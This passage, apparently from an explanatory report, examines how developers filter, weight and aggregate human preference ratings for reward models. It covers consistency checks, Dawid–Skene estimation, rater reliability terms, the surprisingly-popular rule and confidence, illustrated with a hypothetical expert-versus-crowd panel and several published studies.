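| Ratings that stand alone | Plain pairs | Subtle pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 301 | 20 | 321 |
| Right | 1 | 40 | 41 |

Mistakes made up 89% of the removed ratings, so a developer who checked a random sample of them would probably be pleased. But on subtle pairs, two thirds of the removed ratings were right, and the expert gave 32 of those 40 correct ratings. The developer could easily miss this, because plain pairs are so common that the sample would contain few subtle ones.

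Keeping only three ratings out of five would do more damage, because it removes everyone in the minority. The majority label would stay the same, but the developer would lose all of the roughly 110 correct expert judgements that the crowd outvoted, which matters if individual ratings go into the training data. Across the subtle pairs, filtering would reduce the share of ratings that favour the correct response from 46% to 41%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the incorrect response's lead would grow from 0.16 to 0.38.

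A rating that disagrees with the rest is often wrong, but it can also show which pairs need another look. A developer whose raters give written reasons, as NVIDIA's do, could read the dissenter's reason before deleting the rating. A pharmacist's note about the maximum dose would take seconds to read and could be enough to decide the label.

### Raters who contradict themselves

A developer can check whether each rater gives the same judgement when asked again, instead of comparing raters with one another. Ghafouri and colleagues argued that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and searched two datasets for raters who contradicted their own judgements.

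In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100, and some scored the same response more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which one person's scores for an identical response to an identical prompt were at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 57% of these cases to raters who had no real preference, and 32% to raters who formed one on the spot from whatever had caught their attention. Because they selected the cases for their large gaps, these shares don't show how often raters in general contradict themselves.

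The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for such a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a very similar request worded differently.

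Contradictions like that are hard to defend, but some others are less clear. In one pair, the first prompt was about how a security researcher would look for weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the second was a request for detailed steps. A careful rater could find the second more harmful. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that an independent check would help.

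### Whether filtering changed the harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. This would be a large effect, but the figure needs some explanation.

It does not come from repeated or reworded prompts. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, using only labels on which three language models agreed. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and each theme in which that rater had scored at least five prompts:

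inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores chosen at random

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within the theme as across all prompts. The researchers interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a high ratio as a sign that preferences are unstable or absent.

They split the raters at the median for consistency, then repeatedly drew groups of five from each half and from all the raters. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with groups drawn from all the raters, groups from the more consistent half changed the label of 17 prompts, and groups from the less consistent half changed 11.

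Seventeen of 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the paper reports 18.6% and doesn't explain how that figure was calculated. It may combine the two comparisons, since 17 and 11 make 28 prompts, or 18.7%. If so, it overstates the effect of removing the less consistent raters, and 11.3% is the better estimate.

Even that figure applies to unusually difficult material. Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the middle of an 11-step scale of harm, where a small change in the average score can change the label. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't report how many labels would have changed if they had kept a random half of the raters, so some of the 17 changes may be due to chance.

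A bigger problem is that a high ratio may reflect real differences between prompts rather than inconsistency. To build the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of each original prompt that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so a theme can contain very different requests. Suppose five prompts about computer security range from choosing a strong password to writing ransomware. A rater who scores them 5, 25, 50, 75 and 95 has noticed the differences, while one who scores them all between 80 and 90 may be reacting to the topic. The first rater is probably the better judge but would tend to have the higher ratio.

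This could also explain why the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13 points higher on average. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average score was −0.65, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. But people who treat every prompt on an alarming topic as harmful would have both low ratios and high scores. If the low-ratio raters are simply stricter, filtering out the rest changes whose values the labels represent, even if the developer thinks of it as quality control.

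Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they acknowledge that it is still unknown whether this kind of filtering produces a better one.

### Why consistency is the safer filter

Repeated items are a more convincing test than scores within a theme because the item hasn't changed. They are also safer for a skilled rater than any comparison with other raters, as the hypothetical panel shows.

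Suppose the panel's mistakes are random slips, so that each rater judges a repeated pair afresh. The expert would give the same answer twice on 90.5% of plain pairs and 82.0% of subtle ones, while a crowd rater would do so on 74.5% and 54.5%. The expert is more consistent on both types, so filtering by consistency, unlike filtering by agreement, favours the expert whatever the mix of pairs.

If the mistakes instead come from what each rater knows or believes, everyone would give the same answer both times and the filter would remove nobody. It would fail to identify the expert but do no harm. Reality probably lies between these two cases, and the expert doesn't score lower in either one because the crowd shares a mistake.

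Repeating items is also fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that raters don't just remember their answers. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers at random but not to rank careful raters. If a rater would give the same answer on 80% of repeats in the long run, an estimate from 20 repeats would typically be off by about 9 percentage points. With the 100 repeats per rater in their example, it would typically be off by 4 points.

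The choice of repeated items also matters, because a skilled rater may change their mind about two responses that are almost equally good, and this shouldn't count against them. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest setting the threshold with items where one response is obviously better, and reviewing flagged raters before excluding them. A developer could also let raters say they are unsure instead of forcing them to choose.

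A rater can pass the test and still be wrong. Someone who always chooses the longer response will be perfectly consistent, and Carla would pass as easily as Ben. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for a valid judgement.

Removing whole raters may also be too blunt. In the PluriHarms data, the inconsistency ratio varied more between themes (variance 0.036) than between raters (0.008), and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted it well. If the ratio does measure inconsistency, the same person may be reliable on one subject and erratic on another. The raters' average ratios also formed a continuum, with no clear gap between good and bad raters. Any cut-off would keep one rater and remove another with almost the same ratio, which is a reason to give less consistent raters less weight instead of removing them.

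## Weighting raters by estimated reliability

A developer can keep everyone's ratings and let some count for more, instead of removing raters. This can stop four crowd raters from outvoting an expert, but only if the developer knows or can estimate how reliable each rater is on the pair being compared.

### The best weight for a known accuracy

Suppose a rater choosing between responses A and B picks the correct one with probability p, whichever it is, and the developer has no other reason to favour either. The rater's vote for A then multiplies the odds that A is correct by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time.

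If the raters make their mistakes independently, the developer can multiply the factors together. Three 60% raters who vote for B multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5³, or about 3.4. One 90% rater who votes for A still wins, and it would take six of the weaker raters to outweigh that vote. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and gives each rater a weight:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

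The developer adds up the weights of the raters who preferred each response and picks the response with the larger total. If the assumptions hold, no other rule picks the better response more often.

| Rater's accuracy | 35% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.62 | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | 2.75 | 4.60 |

A rater who guesses has no influence. A rater who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B.

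### One weight per rater, or one per kind of pair

In the hypothetical panel of one expert and four crowd raters, the expert is right on 94% of all pairs and each crowd rater on 75%, so their weights are 2.75 and 1.10. The expert and any one crowd rater now outweigh the other three by 3.85 to 3.30, so the crowd raters can overrule the expert only if all four agree.

On a subtle pair, the weighted panel is right if the expert is right and at least one crowd rater agrees, or if the expert is wrong and all four crowd raters are right:

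0.90 × (1 − 0.65⁴) + 0.10 × 0.35⁴ = 0.741

The same calculation for plain pairs gives 0.95 × (1 − 0.15⁴) + 0.05 × 0.85⁴ = 0.976, so the panel is right on 92.9% of all pairs. That is better than a simple majority vote (86.8%) but worse than the expert alone (94.0%), even though the developer knows everyone's overall accuracy exactly.

The loss comes from the pairs on which all four crowd raters oppose the expert. The expert is right on 33 of the about 54 such pairs in every 1,000. Under these weights, a unanimous crowd counts as strong evidence, because four independent raters with 75% accuracy would all be wrong only 0.4% of the time. On subtle pairs, however, the crowd raters are all wrong 18% of the time. In this panel, no rule that uses only the five votes can do better than always following the expert.

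To beat the expert, the developer has to know which pairs are subtle and use separate weights for them:

| | Weight on plain pairs | Weight on subtle pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2.94 | 2.20 |
| Each crowd rater | 1.73 | −0.62 |

On plain pairs, these weights give the same result as a majority vote, because three crowd raters outweigh the expert and the fourth crowd rater combined. On subtle pairs, the rule nearly always follows the expert. The one exception is when all five raters choose the same response. The crowd's four negative weights then add up to −2.48, which outweighs the expert's vote, and the rule picks the other response. That choice is right 57% of the time, but it has little effect on the total, so a developer who ignored the crowd on subtle pairs would do almost as well.

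| Rule | Right on plain pairs | Right on subtle pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 98.3% | 40.6% | 86.8% |
| One weight per rater | 97.6% | 74.1% | 92.9% |
| Expert alone | 95.0% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Separate weights for each kind of pair | 98.3% | 90.4% | 96.7% |

So a single reliability score per rater is not enough, because the crowd raters are useful on plain pairs and misleading on subtle ones. The developer might sort pairs by subject, for example by treating every question about medicines as subtle. Some pairs will end up in the wrong group, which makes negative weights risky. All five raters agree on the correct response for about half of plain pairs, and negative weights would give every one of those pairs the wrong label if it were sorted as subtle. It is safer to ignore the crowd and follow the expert on any pair sorted as subtle. With that rule, treating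 a plain pair as subtle lowers the chance of a correct label only from 98% to 95%, while treating a subtle pair as plain lowers it from 90% to 41%. The developer should therefore let the crowd outvote the expert only when at least 94% sure that a pair is plain.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Developers rarely know their raters' accuracy. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published an algorithm that estimates it from the ratings alone. The algorithm guesses the correct labels, uses them to estimate each rater's accuracy, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change.

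Here is a simplified version with five raters and eight pairs:

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B |
| Sven | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | B |
| Kim | A | A | A | A | A | B | A | A |
| Leo | B | B | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| Noor | A | B | B | A | B | B | B | A |
| Majority | A | B | A | A | B | B | A | A |

The algorithm starts with the majority's labels. Rosa and Sven each match seven of the eight, so their estimated accuracy is 87.5% and each of their votes has odds of 7 to 1. Kim, Leo and Noor each match six, which gives 75% and odds of 3 to 1.

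Next, the algorithm uses these odds to recalculate every label. On pair 8, Rosa and Sven chose B and the other three chose A. The odds in favour of B are (7 × 7) / (3 × 3 × 3) = 49/27, so the probability that B is correct is 64%, and the label changes from A to B. On the other pairs, the majority's label is correct with a probability of at least 99%.

The algorithm then re-estimates each rater's accuracy. A vote for B on pair 8 now counts as 0.64 of a correct answer and a vote for A as 0.36. The estimates for Rosa and Sven rise to 95%, while those for the others fall to 67%. With these accuracies, the probability that B is correct on pair 8 rises to 98%.

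Dawid and Skene's full version estimates how often each rater gives each label for each possible correct label, rather than a single accuracy per rater. This is useful when a rater sorting responses into harmless and harmful calls nearly everything harmless. The full version also estimates how common each correct label is.

Rosa and Sven's answer prevails on pair 8 because they agree with each other on every pair, while Kim, Leo and Noor make their other mistakes on different pairs. This pattern is reasonable evidence of skill if the raters worked independently, but the calculation would give the same result if Sven had copied Rosa's answers.

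### When most raters share a mistake

The algorithm assumes that raters err independently, so it interprets a shared mistake as agreement on the truth. If a developer applied the simplified version to a very large number of the hypothetical panel's ratings, the estimates would settle near these values:

| Share of pairs that are subtle | Expert's true accuracy | Expert's estimated accuracy | Crowd rater's true accuracy | Crowd rater's estimated accuracy |
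|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 85% | 75% | 82% |
| 40% | 93% | 73% | 65% | 78% |

On subtle pairs, the crowd's mistakes often become the provisional labels, and disagreeing with them lowers the expert's estimated reliability. When 20% of pairs are subtle, the expert still has the highest estimate, but the lead is so small that the weights produce the same labels as a simple majority vote. At 40%, the expert has the lowest estimate of the five raters.

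Fitting the algorithm separately to the subtle pairs would make the results worse. It would estimate an accuracy of 65% for each crowd rater and 10% for the expert, when the true figures are 35% and 90%. Both sets of accuracies predict exactly the same pattern of agreement, because swapping every correct answer for the incorrect one doesn't change who agrees with whom. The algorithm starts from the majority's labels, so it settles on the wrong set. It would then label 90% of the subtle pairs incorrectly, far more than the majority vote does.

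A few gold labels are enough to fix this. Suppose a specialist works out the correct response for three of the subtle pairs. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 97% chance of getting at least two of the three right, while a rater who is right 10% of the time has a 3% chance. The developer can then be fairly confident about which set of estimates to use, and the panel's accuracy rises to 96.7%.

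If the developer can't sort the pairs, gold labels for a random sample still help. On 50 pairs, the expert would be right about 47 times and each crowd rater about 37 or 38 times. Those counts lead to roughly the overall weights, which give an accuracy of about 93%. The developer should estimate the weights from those 50 pairs alone, because the crowd's mistaken labels will outweigh the gold labels if the 50 pairs are mixed in with 950 others.

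The gold pairs also need to include difficult items, because these show which raters notice things that others miss. On items with an obvious answer, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for calibrating consistency checks, the expert would score about 95% and the crowd raters about 85%. Weights based on those scores would give the same result as a majority vote.

### A reliability term in the reward model

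The Bradley–Terry formula can also include a term for the rater. In the most common version, Liu and colleagues explain, a parameter β multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β_i (r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, a rater with a β of 3 prefers A 95% of the time, a rater with a β of 1 does so 73% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0 does so 50% of the time. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (r_A − r_B), where p is the probability of preferring A. So β is the amount that each point of difference between the scores adds to the log-odds of preferring A.

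This version accounts for how close the two responses' scores are. If the scores differ by only 0.2, even the rater with a β of 3 prefers the higher-scoring response just 65% of the time, so a wrong choice on that pair does little to lower that rater's estimated reliability. The raters also don't need to judge the same pairs, because the same reward model scores every pair. Each rater's influence on the scores depends on β, and a rater with a β of 0 has none.

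Training can estimate the scores and every rater's β together, but the formula depends only on the product of β and the difference in scores. Doubling every β and halving every difference therefore leaves the predictions unchanged, which is harmless. Reversing the sign of both also leaves them unchanged, which is the mirror-image problem again, because the model fits equally well whether raters are assumed to mostly prefer good responses or bad ones.

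In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) studied how training settles on one of the two. Their method gives each rater a "trust" value, which can be positive, near zero or negative. All their raters were simulated. Reliable ones tended to prefer the better option, random ones guessed, and adversarial ones tended to prefer the worse option. The raters compared short sequences of behaviour, such as a robot's movements, and no two raters judged the same pair.

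The method starts with nearly zero trust in every rater, rescales trust so that all raters have equal influence, and sets every score to zero. The first update therefore follows the majority. After that, raters who agree with the emerging scores gain trust, which moves the scores further in the same direction. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues ran 200 simulations for each of three groups of raters and counted how often the learned scores matched the true ones reasonably well (a correlation above 0.5). They also tried starting from large random scores.

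| Simulated raters | Right direction, starting from zero | Right direction, starting from large random scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. Random raters made little difference. When adversarial raters were in the majority, the method treated them as reliable and reversed the judgements of the truly reliable raters.

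When the reliable raters were in the majority, the learned scores worked well for training. In one simulated robot-arm task with three reliable raters and one adversarial one, the trained system succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a system trained on the true reward. A system that treated all four raters equally hardly ever succeeded. Much of this benefit came from reversing the adversarial rater's judgements, and few real raters are likely to prefer the worse response so consistently. When the adversarial rater chose the worse option only some of the time, the method mostly gave its judgements little weight.

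The failure with three adversarial raters is more relevant to skilled dissent, because crowd raters can have the same effect without bad intentions. If most of them prefer polished answers with hidden mistakes, they act like the adversarial majority on those answers, and the method would learn to reverse the pharmacist's judgement. If the crowd is right on most other pairs, the reward model would still favour better answers overall, but the method would trust the pharmacist less.

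Hosseini and colleagues suggest using outside evidence to fix the direction but leave this to future work. They mention an earlier method by Czempin and colleagues, which used a small set of trusted comparisons to choose among versions of the trained model. They also describe similar methods for language models, including RE-PO, which alternates between estimating each rater's reliability and estimating which labels are correct, much as Dawid and Skene's algorithm does.

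### Reliability that varies by subject

A single β per rater has the same weakness as a single log-odds weight, as Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) pointed out in *The Expertise Problem*. They simulated four raters who each specialised in one region of the possible behaviours and became less reliable the further a comparison was from that region. They then used the raters' judgements to train a system on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk.

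For each comparison, the researchers chose either a random rater or the one with the most relevant expertise. On the walking task, choosing the expert raised the average final reward from 259 to 890. On the pole-balancing task, it rose from 396 to 756, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only five runs and a standard deviation of more than 330 in each condition.

The researchers gave the algorithm each rater's expertise instead of having it estimate this. The results therefore show how much it would help to know who is skilled at what, but not whether a developer can find out. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this information isn't directly available for real people.

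No rater was good at some of the comparisons, which paired behaviours from different regions, so each specialist understood at most one of the two. On the walking task, comparing similar behaviours instead raised the average reward a little further, from 890 to 950. On the pole task, it lowered the reward from 756 to 580, possibly because very similar behaviours gave the system little to learn from. Raters could face the same problem with a preference pair in which one response has a medical error and the other a legal one. No weighting of the existing raters would help if none of them knew both subjects.

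Later methods estimate reliability separately for different conditions. Liu and colleagues describe one that lets β vary with the type of prompt and another that predicts it from the rater's background. Both need more data than a single β, because each estimate uses fewer ratings. If most raters make the same mistake on one type of prompt, a separate estimate for that type could also have the wrong sign, as it did on the panel's subtle pairs.

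### What happened with real crowd raters

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) tested reliability weights on both real and simulated raters. Their method, *REALM*, trains a language model to label text or answer multiple-choice questions while it estimates each rater's expertise. It assumes the following:

P(rater gives a label) = β × P(model gives that label) + (1 − β) / number of labels

Here β runs from 0, for a rater who picks labels at random, to 1, for a rater who follows the model's own probabilities. If a rater's labels don't fit what the model is learning from everyone else, that rater's β falls and their labels lose influence.

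The real ratings came from four public datasets with known correct labels. From each, the researchers used the labels of the raters who had agreed most and least often with the correct ones, such as the top 150 and bottom 150 for the dataset on personal attacks. They compared REALM with a model that ignored who gave each label, and with models trained on labels from a majority vote or from Dawid and Skene's algorithm. The table gives each method's accuracy with a 250-million-parameter model, using all the selected raters' labels.

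| Dataset | Rater ignored | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia (2 labels) | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia (3 labels) | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Positive or negative film reviews (2 labels) | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments (7 labels) | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

REALM did best on the first three datasets. On personal attacks, it came close to the 96.3% reached by a model trained on the correct labels. It made almost no difference on the emotions dataset, where trained raters of similar quality supplied the labels. This is expected, since weighting raters can only help if some are better than others.

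These gains are probably larger than most developers would see. The researchers used only the best and worst raters, which made the two groups unusually easy to tell apart, and they needed the correct labels to select them. However, the method itself did not use those labels. It also worked when each text had only one label, in which case neither majority voting nor Dawid and Skene's algorithm can be used.

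The simulations combined one expert, who gave the correct answer 90% of the time, with two raters who gave it only 10% of the time. When all three answered every question, Dawid and Skene's algorithm did worse than ignoring the raters' identities on all five question sets. On a set of science questions, for example, it reached 19.4%, compared with 44.9% when the model ignored who had answered and 56.6% for REALM. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the unreliable majority pulled the algorithm towards the wrong labels. REALM probably did better because its language model had already learned something about the subject, so the expert's answers fitted its predictions better than the others did. That advantage would shrink on questions where the model makes the same mistakes as the majority.

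REALM nearly always ranked its simulated raters in the right order. With five or ten raters of graded ability, the rank correlation between true and learned expertise was between 0.82 and 1.00. But the learned values were much less accurate on questions with two options, the format of preference pairs. On a two-option set about everyday physical tasks, the rater who was right 90% of the time got a learned expertise (β) of only 0.28. Under REALM's formula, the correct value is 0.8, and 0.28 corresponds to being right about 64% of the time.

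A rater's reliability is hard to estimate because different explanations can fit the same choices. Suppose a rater chooses A on 70% of similar pairs. These choices could come from a perfect rater if the model gave A a probability of 0.7, or from a rater with a β of 0.5 if the model gave A a probability of 0.9. With more than two options, random guesses spread over several wrong answers, which makes them easier to recognise.

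Poor estimates did little damage with three raters, because the expert still had the highest β. But as more raters who were right only 10% of the time were added, REALM's accuracy on the physical tasks fell from 65.2% with three raters to 54.3% with five and 43.6% with ten, which is worse than guessing. On two-option questions, these added raters were consistently wrong, and REALM has no negative weights to represent that. They are an extreme version of the crowd raters on subtle pairs, and the result suggests that REALM is unreliable for finding one expert among many people who share a mistake.

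Ghiasvand and colleagues also tried separate expertise values for each subject. Each of three simulated raters was right 90% of the time on one set of questions and 10% of the time on the other two. With nine expertise values to learn, the largest model scored 61.4%, compared with 54.9% when training ignored the raters' identities and 64.8% when it used the correct answers. REALM was given the set each question came from, information a developer would have if prompts were already sorted by subject. The test didn't require it to identify the subtle questions within a subject, which is harder.

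### What finer scales add

A rater's choice between A and B reveals little about how to interpret that rater's judgement. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, tested whether a learned way of combining ratings is more useful when the rating scale is finer. They had 39 crowd raters in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable they felt discussing politics at family gatherings, on an 11-point scale. The researchers then converted the answers to 5-point and 2-point scales.

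The raters were split into a group of 20 and a group of 19. A neural network learned to predict the spread of the second group's answers from the individual answers of some raters in the first. The alternative was a simple average of the same raters' answers, adjusted towards the typical spread across all questions.

| Scale | How many fewer raters the network needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|
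| 2 points | About 6% (17 instead of 18) |
| 5 points | About 44% |
| 11 points | About 54% |

The network can learn, for example, that a mildly negative rating from a usually harsh rater means something different from the same rating from a generous one. When the simple average is used to estimate what share of people would give a certain score or lower, it only uses whether each rating is above that score, so it discards more information as the scale gets finer.

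The saving was smaller on measures closer to those used for training reward models, at about 29% with five points and 36% with eleven. Training the network also takes extra ratings. In an example from Kagrecha and colleagues, a developer wants labels for 10,000 items and would otherwise collect 20 ratings for each, or 200,000 in total. With the network, the developer would need 14 per item, plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training items, or 160,000 in total.

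These answers came from real people, but the questions had no correct answers, and the network was trained to predict what the other raters would say. That makes sense for a developer who wants to know a community's views, but it would be a poor way to find the pharmacist, whose rating of a dangerous answer does little to predict how a crowd that misses the danger will rate it. A developer could train the same kind of network to predict gold labels instead, so that raters who are right gain influence. This would require far more gold labels than the three that were enough to correct the panel's weights on subtle pairs.

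## Recognising skilled raters when there is no answer key

Ben and Carla, two of the hypothetical raters who judged 100 pairs, each disagree with the majority on 20 of them, but only Ben is right. Without an answer key, a developer has to look for signs that usually go with skill. One is agreement with other raters, but this counts against Ben on those 20 pairs. Other signs are that a rater can tell similar items apart, gives answers that prove more popular than people predicted, is confident, gives persuasive reasons, or makes judgements that later outcomes support.

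### Consistent and discriminating

A rater who gives every answer a 4 is perfectly consistent and perfectly useless. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed measuring two things together: how much a rater's scores differ between items, and how little they change when the same item returns. They named the resulting ratio the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index, partly after the statistician William Cochran, who had compared measurement scales in a similar way:

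CWS = variance between the rater's average scores for different items / variance between the rater's repeated scores for the same item

Suppose four raters score the same four medical answers from 1 to 7, and score them again a week later.

| Rater | First scores | Second scores | Variance between items | Variance within items | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the doses | 6, 5, 2, 3 | 6, 4, 2, 3 | 3.06 | 0.125 | 24.5 |
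| Gives nearly everything a 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Clicks at random | 6, 2, 5, 3 | 3, 5, 2, 6 | 0.33 | 4.5 | 0.07 |
| Scores by length | 7, 2, 6, 3 | 7, 2, 6, 4 | 5.23 | 0.125 | 41.8 |

The first rater's average scores are 6, 4.5, 2 and 3, which have a variance of 3.06. Only the second answer's score changed, from 5 to 4. Those two scores have a variance of 0.5, so the average variance across the four answers is 0.125.

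The index exposes both the second and third raters, whereas a simple consistency check would have caught only the one who clicks at random. The index also avoids a problem with the ratio that Ghafouri and colleagues used on harm ratings, which could penalise a rater for noticing real differences between prompts on one theme. But a high CWS shows only that a rater is measuring something reliably, not that it is the right thing. The rater who scores by length gets the highest CWS of the four, because length is easy to see and to judge the same way twice.

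The developer can narrow this gap by choosing the items carefully. If the answers all have the same length and layout and differ only in whether the dose is right, a rater can discriminate between them only by noticing the dose. But somebody has to know which doses are wrong to build such a set, so the developer still needs a small answer key.

### Answers more popular than people predict

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people think it is Philadelphia. Those who know the right answer usually also know that most people get it wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, based a voting rule on this. They ask each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

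Their idealised example shows how the rule works. Suppose everyone agrees on some background facts. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 out of 21 people would say yes, and if it weren't, 2 out of 3 still would. Before consulting their own memory, people put the probability that it is the capital at 7/12. Someone whose memory says yes then updates this to:

(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3

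This person expects the share of yes votes to be 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% = 86%. By the same calculation, someone who votes no is 5/6 confident of being right and expects 71% of people to vote yes. The average prediction is 81%. Only 67% vote yes, so "no", the correct answer, is more popular than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues compare this with a question most people get right, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. People start out doubtful, with odds of 2 to 1 against, and only one in six would say yes if it weren't the capital.

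| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | No | Yes |
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidences but different correct answers, so no rule that uses only those inputs can get both right. A majority vote gets Philadelphia wrong, while weighting each vote by the log-odds of its stated confidence gets Columbia wrong. The weighting fails because one vote at odds of 5 to 1 outweighs two at odds of 2 to 1.

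Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, and 48% fewer on state capitals. On the 290 questions where they recorded respondents' confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

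The artwork example is the closest to the problem of skilled dissent. Most works are cheap, so people reasonably guess a low price for a painting they don't recognise. An average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each voter had relied on the fact that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that fact once per person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

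A developer could use the rule by asking raters what percentage of other raters will prefer each response. Suppose 100 raters compare the two painkiller answers. Thirty notice the dangerous advice about cold remedies and choose Response 1, but predict that 25% of raters will do the same. The other 70 choose Response 2 and predict that 10% will choose Response 1. Response 1 wins because its 30% share of the vote is higher than the average prediction of 14.5%.

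However, the numbers would be the same if those 30 raters had chosen Response 1 because they hate headings, and everyone else had assumed that people like headings. The rule rewards any view whose popularity people underestimate. Knowledge is a good explanation for such a surprise on a factual question, but on a question of taste, the surprise may only show that most people misunderstand a minority's preferences.

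The rule also works better with large crowds than with the small panels that developers usually hire. On a panel of five, one vote is 20% of the total. If the raters predict on average that 15% will choose Response 1, a single mistaken vote for it is enough to make it win. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, small samples gave good but imperfect results.

Raters may also have little idea what others will choose. In the general-knowledge study, the only one that recruited from Amazon Mechanical Turk, people predicted splits between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. When predictions are close to even, the surprisingly popular answer is usually the majority's, and the rule made only 14% fewer errors in that study. Prelec and colleagues also prove only that the rule finds the best answer given the evidence people have. It can't find an informed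 minority if everyone on the panel lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Whether confidence is a sign of skill

Raters' confidence is easy to collect, but it doesn't reliably show who is right, because a rater who doesn't know that there is a trap can't lower their confidence to account for it. In the state capitals study, those who wrongly said yes to Philadelphia were about as confident as those who correctly said no. Ada, who believed the advice about cold remedies, had no reason to doubt herself either.

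Confidence may become more informative once a rater has had to defend a judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) makes it possible to examine this, and the effects of discussion, on a task with no answer key. Baig and colleagues, working at Anthropic and its fellowship programme, asked experienced researchers to judge proposals for research on AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. They wanted to build a benchmark of how well AI models predict such judgements.

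The ten researchers had six months to four years of experience in the field. A language model had written 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts that described a research need. Four researchers judged each set of three. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for the set. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher could revise their own scores.

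Because the pairs talked separately, Baig and colleagues could compare each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. This strengthens the design because a persuasive partner can't directly raise agreement with the other pair. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the two sides preferred the same proposal, excluding ties, with the number of comparisons in brackets. Guessing would give 50%.

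| Reported confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (109) | 46% (91) |
| Medium | 49% (149) | 42% (136) |
| Strong | 59% (70) | 68% (58) |
| All | 53% (328) | 49% (285) |

Experienced researchers working alone agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion by itself did not help. Only strong-confidence judgements after discussion agreed clearly more than 50% of the time. Baig and colleagues describe a 15-point improvement, from 53% to 68%, but this combines two changes. Six points come from selecting strong-confidence judgements, which already agreed 59% of the time before discussion. The other nine are the rise from 59% to 68% among strong-confidence judgements after discussion. With so few comparisons, chance alone would typically move that difference by eight or nine points.

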